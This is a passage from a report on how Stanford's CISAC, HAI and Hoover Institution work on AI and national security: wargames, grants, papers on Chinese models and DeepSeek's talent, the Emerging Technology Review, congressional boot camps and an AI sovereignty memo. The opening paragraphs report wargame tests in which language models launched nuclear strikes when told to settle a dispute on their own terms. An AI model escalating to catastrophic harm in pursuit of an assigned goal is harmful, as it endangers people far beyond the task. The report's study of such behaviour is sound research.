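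A model's goals also affect whether it escalates. The same War on the Rocks article describes a test in which models resolved a crisis peacefully, even after the testers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when the testers ordered that side to settle a long-running dispute on its own terms.

Neither Payne nor the CSIS team had human players, so their work can't show whether current models are more or less warlike than experts in the same position. The Stanford team could make that comparison, but only for models that are now out of date. The comparison required both people who run wargames with officials and people who test language models, which is probably why the team came from three centres.

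### The HAI and Hoover grants

In April 2026, HAI and Hoover's Technology Policy Accelerator invited proposals for a new grant programme on AI and geopolitics. Each team needed two leaders, one from a technical field and one from the social sciences or humanities. That August the funders awarded $100,000 each to three projects, which will run until 31 July 2027, according to the Hoover Institution.

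The project closest to CISAC's work, led by Kochenderfer and Amy Zegart, is on nuclear proliferation. Satellites produce far more images than analysts can check by hand. The team plans to build AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves) to search satellite photographs, videos and documents in several languages. The agents would look for signs that a country is buying nuclear equipment illegally or building undeclared facilities.

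The researchers also plan to create a standard test of how reliably the system works. That may be the hardest part, because secret nuclear sites are very rare. Even a fairly accurate system could produce mostly false alarms, and the test would need to count those as well as the sites the agents missed.

CISAC is not a named funder of the programme. When Stanford HAI announced the awards on 10 August, it described Kochenderfer as a professor and HAI senior fellow. FSI announced his CISAC appointment three months later, so the grant should not be counted as a CISAC project. From January, however, Kochenderfer will be a co-director of CISAC while leading research on one of its oldest subjects, with seven months of the grant left. Some CISAC scholars may already be involved, since the funders say the team includes nonproliferation researchers but name only its two leaders.

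Hoover and HAI each gave money to one of their own senior people, Zegart and Kochenderfer respectively. This is not unusual when a university funds its own staff, but neither announcement explains who chose the winners.

The other two awards are further from CISAC's usual subjects. The political scientist Michael Tomz and the computer scientist Diyi Yang will use an AI interviewer to compare public opinion about AI in the United States and China. The communication scholar Jennifer Pan and the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo will use past US-China trade cases to study AI agents that write and summarise public comments for governments. They want to know whether agents built on Chinese models give officials different information from those built on American ones.

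### Recent papers on Chinese AI and biosecurity

CISAC and HAI share a recent publication, *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025), on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Its five authors include Christopher Manning of HAI and Graham Webster of CISAC. HAI published the brief in December 2025 under its own name and DigiChina's, and CISAC lists it as a DigiChina collaboration with HAI. This is stronger evidence of a tie than HAI's 2024 brief on escalation, because both CISAC and HAI contributed authors.

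Meinhardt and colleagues found that models from Chinese developers made up 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8% for models from American developers. In September 2025, 63% of the new modified models on the site were based on Chinese ones. They warned that nobody has complete data on who uses open models, because people can run them on their own computers. A download also doesn't show that anyone put the model to serious use.

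Hoover and HAI collaborated on *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), which traced the careers of the 223 people who wrote the first five technical papers from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. More than half had never left China to study or work. Hoover published the paper in April 2025, and HAI followed in May with its own brief, *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025).

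In June 2026, Zegart and Emerson Johnston extended the analysis to seven papers and 356 researchers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could find, 53.5% had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The Hoover Institution credits the update to its accelerator and HAI, and does not mention CISAC. HAI therefore worked with CISAC on China's models and with Hoover on the people who build them, although all three centres could have contributed to either project.

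In biosecurity, the most prominent recent work on AI seems to be Hoover's alone. The Washington Times (2025) reported in October that, according to a Hoover publication, the combination of biotechnology and AI is one of the fastest-growing security threats to the United States. The newspaper quoted Drew Endy and identified him only as a Hoover senior fellow. He also holds a courtesy post at FSI, but that does not make the report a joint study with CISAC.

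## Reports and briefings for policymakers

Hoover runs the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (SETR) through Zegart's accelerator. The review's three named partners are Hoover, the School of Engineering and HAI. CISAC is not a partner and reaches officials mostly through GTG, although its scholars also speak at events that other centres host.

### How scholars produce the review

The third yearly edition came out in January 2026. Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state who directs Hoover, co-chairs the project with Zegart and Jennifer Widom, the dean of engineering. Herbert Lin, the editor-in-chief, has a current CISAC post, but none of the three co-chairs does. Other CISAC scholars may have contributed, since more than 100 people from 40 departments and institutes took part.

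In Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026), the co-chairs write that tenured science and engineering professors led the review of each field and gave seminars to the other contributors. More than a dozen postdocs and undergraduates interviewed faculty and drafted background material, and social scientists helped make the results readable for non-specialists. Fei-Fei Li of HAI advised on the review's AI chapter in 2023 and was still on the review's faculty council in 2026.

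The co-chairs say they offer no specific policy recommendations because their mission is "informing, not advocating". They are less neutral in the foreword, where they argue that American leadership in technology matters to the whole world and that only the federal government can pay for large, risky projects in basic science. The second argument may well be right, but federal funding would also benefit research universities such as Stanford.

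### What the AI chapter covers

The contributors finished the AI chapter in September 2025, and its account of what AI agents can't do is already out of date. The policy material is less dated, and describes a contest in which American companies build the most capable models while China spreads existing AI through its schools, factories and government. China also releases open models that other countries adopt.

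Stanford University's AI chapter describes three options for export controls without recommending one. Washington can try to hold rivals back, speed up innovation and the spread of American products, or attempt both. The chapter warns that controls may become less effective as open models spread and developers learn to train models with less computing power. Stanford University's executive summary goes further on semiconductors, stating that containment limits China in the short term but will probably push it to build a separate technology base that is harder for the West to pressure.

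The chapter also warns that even the most advanced AI models fail in unpredictable ways and are vulnerable to cyberattacks. It then covers the shortage of academic researchers. In 2022, about 71% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry and 20% stayed in academia, according to data from HAI's AI Index.

The chapter has one paragraph on military use, covering weapons, command and control, logistics, training, and officers' fear of falling behind Russia and China. The chapter doesn't mention nuclear weapons or escalation, the subjects of CISAC's AI fellowships and the Stanford wargames. The co-chairs raise the nuclear danger in the foreword. They call scientific cooperation with China essential for reducing shared risks, including disasters involving AI in nuclear command and control, and point out that American and Soviet scientists worked together on nuclear safety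 during the Cold War.

### The launch and the briefings

Hoover and the School of Engineering launched the 2026 edition in the US Capitol on 28 January with Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Dave McCormick, a Republican. Rice told the audience that the report was about understanding the technologies, which would lead to better policy. She also said that the United States needs to lead in them, because a free press and elected representatives can hold democratic governments to account.

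According to the Hoover Institution, Zegart named three trends from the previous year: growing rivalry with China, greater awareness that the government needs to avoid surprises such as DeepSeek, and wider recognition that basic research needs more money. Widom said that about a third of officials' questions were about AI when she first discussed the project with them two years earlier, and that now "it seems to be 95% AI."

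The review's experts also briefed officials in the White House, Congress, federal departments and the intelligence agencies during the previous year, according to the Hoover Institution. The co-chairs say they "organized and participated in" programmes that included multi-day AI boot camps for congressional staff. HAI runs a boot camp of that kind, so SETR and HAI may both have recorded the same event.

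### From cyber boot camps to AI boot camps

CISAC and Hoover sponsored the first congressional boot camp, on cybersecurity, in August 2014. Zegart, then CISAC's co-director, and Lin convened it. Two dozen staffers heard from 25 speakers and played officials and company executives in a simulated cyber crisis, according to CISAC's *Inaugural cyber boot camp brings congressional staffers to Silicon Valley*. At the 2017 event, staffers ran a fictitious company, Frizzle, during a simulated cyberattack.

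The named hosts changed as the subject moved towards AI:

| Year | Subject | Named hosts and sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Cybersecurity | CISAC, Hoover |
| 2015 | Cybersecurity | CISAC, FSI, Hoover, Stanford Cyber Initiative |
| 2017 | Cybersecurity | CISAC, FSI, Hoover, Stanford Cyber Initiative, Stuart Family Congressional Fellowship Program |
| 2019 | Cybersecurity and AI | Hoover |
| 2022 onwards | AI | HAI |

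Stanford News' *Cybersecurity boot camp draws congressional staffers to Stanford* names the 2015 hosts. The 2019 entry is less certain because it relies on a photo caption that names only Hoover.

HAI's first AI boot camp was in August 2022. In Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), its directors thanked Zegart, Lin and Russell Wald for founding the 2014 event. Wald had worked on government affairs at Hoover and is now HAI's executive director. Elena Cryst, HAI's director of policy and society, previously held director roles at CISAC and the Cyber Policy Center. The people who organise HAI's outreach therefore know the other centres well, even though HAI is the only named host.

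CISAC scholars played a large part in the 2022 programme. Harold Trinkunas, CISAC's deputy director, spoke with Zegart about AI and intelligence, and Andrew Grotto spoke about deepfakes. HAI already listed Grotto's programme, GTG, under CISAC three years before the Cyber Policy Center closed. Oriana Skylar Mastro and Graham Webster discussed China, and Anthony Corso and Mykel Kochenderfer taught the session on safe AI. Trinkunas, Mastro and Corso later worked together on the Taiwan wargame.

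By August 2026, only one of the 15 numbered sessions was on national security, though at 90 minutes it was the longest. Colin Kahl, whom HAI listed as a CISAC senior fellow, spoke alongside Zegart and the computer scientist Yejin Choi. Bradley Boyd of the Future of Decision-Making Project moderated. HAI listed Boyd as a current fellow at the Gordian Knot Center, also at Stanford, and as formerly at CISAC. Kochenderfer again taught safe AI.

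The main dinner speakers at Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were Rice, Li and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Huang can explain the chip business better than almost anyone, but his company has a direct financial interest in the export controls that Congress debates.

The boot camps are small, with 24 staffers attending in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024, according to travel disclosures cited in LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers*. The 2024 group included 13 from each party. HAI reaches many more officials through other programs. Stanford HAI's *Policy* page describes a training series for federal employees at all levels, which HAI designed with the General Services Administration and the White House budget office, and a free online course for public servants around the world.

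### GTG's memo on AI sovereignty

CISAC's clearest recent attempt to advise Washington on AI is the memo by GTG and the Carnegie Endowment. The two organisations developed the memo's ideas further at a workshop on 17 June 2026 with experts from industry, universities and civil society. The workshop description doesn't mention any government participants.

The researchers suggest that "AI agency" may be a better term than AI sovereignty, because few governments believe they can build everything themselves. Most want to be able to make their own choices while the United States and China dominate the technology. They will probably combine guaranteed access to foreign models with some domestic capacity in case that access ends. Some can bargain with minerals, cheap energy, valuable data or a large market. But a country might be able to threaten to withhold these only once, because suppliers would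 then look elsewhere.

The memo's most useful finding for security scholars is that governments in these debates seldom focus on cyberattacks, biological threats or rogue AI agents, and worry more about depending on foreign companies and being cut off. When the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, the incident showed that such models could be dangerous, but other countries reacted mostly to the discovery that Washington had a "kill switch".

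The researchers consider a bargain in which the United States would guarantee access to its best models in return for commitments on safety and security. The idea resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounce nuclear weapons can receive help with civilian nuclear energy. The memo describes several obstacles. Many governments don't trust American promises, some have nothing that Washington wants, and warnings about catastrophe don't persuade countries with more immediate economic problems. According to CISAC, many people also doubt that the US government can carry out such a complex strategy.

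HAI published its own brief on AI sovereignty on 15 July, four weeks after the workshop. The brief, written by four people from HAI, surveys the products that companies sell to governments under that label. According to Stanford HAI's summary, it recommends managing dependence on other countries instead of seeking full self-sufficiency. The two teams largely agree, but they didn't work together.

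GTG lists its Track II exchanges under cybersecurity, not AI. Such meetings can give scholars access to people whom officials can't easily meet. Outsiders have trouble assessing them because participants often keep the discussions private.

### Two papers on surprise and talent

Lin gives the government more direct advice in his own work than in the review he edits. In May, Hoover published *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) under its own name. The paper defines such a surprise as a technological development that unexpectedly overturns basic planning assumptions, changes a strategic field and requires a major response. The surprise may come from a new discovery, its timing, an unexpected use, rapid adoption, delayed side effects or a combination of technologies.

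Langan Riekhof and Lin's main example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which shocked American policymakers but few AI researchers, who could follow China's progress in papers and patents. US export controls had limited DeepSeek's access to advanced chips, so its engineers wrote software that got more out of the hardware they had. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame the surprise on too little contact between officials and researchers, and on the assumption that better hardware is always the answer. They recommend appointing an official devil's advocate, rehearsing responses, and asking scientists to work out what a rival could build under its actual constraints.

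Their definition has a weakness, which they partly acknowledge. If a surprise counts as strategic only when it calls for a major response, policymakers can partly decide what qualifies. A government could ignore a serious development and then say it was never strategic.

In *The 2026 US Talent Report*, which Stanford HAI published on 28 September, Zegart and Emerson Johnston assess how well the United States develops, attracts and keeps people with scientific and technical skills. They warn that its advantages over China are shrinking fast. The report broadens their study of talent from DeepSeek's staff to the whole American workforce.

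### Where the advice differs

SETR, the boot camps and the memo have overlapping audiences but different purposes. SETR is a primer for officials and business leaders, while HAI's boot camps introduce congressional staff to topics ranging from chips to healthcare. GTG's memo is for people who already work on AI strategy. It expresses the most scepticism about American policy, perhaps because GTG's researchers began by asking what other countries want.

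Scholars at all of these centres take competition with China seriously, but they disagree about how it is going and how to measure it. HAI's leaders told staffers in August 2026 that the United States was still the "undisputed leader in AI". Johnston and Zegart's warning a month later was gloomier, although a country can be ahead while its lead shrinks. At an FSI panel in May, Grotto compared the contest to a decathlon, because a country can win some events and lose others. He said China already competes strongly on price and increasingly on quality, and that it invests in poorer regions that big American companies tend to neglect.

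Views differ more sharply on what rivals can agree on. The 2025 edition of the *Stanford Emerging Technology Review* warned that strategic competitors may find it impossible to agree on regulating basic AI research. A year later, the co-chairs called cooperation with China essential. The two positions are compatible if cooperation means preventing accidents, which both sides want to avoid, and leaves each side free to do the research it likes. Kochenderfer hopes for international consensus on responsible AI, a more ambitious goal that would have to overcome the problem described in the 2025 edition.

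At the SETR launch, Li warned against an overly negative view of AI, saying the technology could help find new materials and a cure for cancer. The biologists and security scholars at FSI's May panel were more worried. Drew Endy said AI could make it easier for people to misuse biology, but he was more concerned that talk about AI might lead governments to start biological weapons programmes out of fear that others already had them. Li and Endy could both be right, since the same tools can help people design both medicines and toxins.

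### Evidence of influence

Events and briefings do not show that anyone changed a policy as a result. Hoover, HAI and CISAC do not name any law or official document that cites the 2026 review, the sovereignty memo or the papers on surprise and talent. Officials can use advice without citing it, but then outsiders cannot check whether they did.

Organisers of the older cyber boot camps have made a few more specific claims about their influence. Zegart said that a lawyer for Senator John McCain attended one, and that McCain then consulted CISAC and Hoover on cybersecurity. Lin said that former participants regularly called him for advice on legislation, and that the boot camp had helped him get a place on President Obama's cybersecurity commission, according to CISAC's *Exploring cybersecurity, Capitol Hill-style*. These accounts are plausible, but they come from the organisers, who name no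 law, and many of the conversations were confidential. The House Committee on Homeland Security held a formal hearing at Hoover in May 2025, but the subject was again cybersecurity, according to The Stanford Daily's *US House Committee on Homeland Security urges cybersecurity action at Stanford hearing* (2025).

HAI has the best claim to a visible result in AI policy, though not in security. By its own account, it led the effort by universities and lawmakers to create the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing power and data. Li served on the project's federal task force in 2021 and 2022, and the government began a pilot in January 2024.
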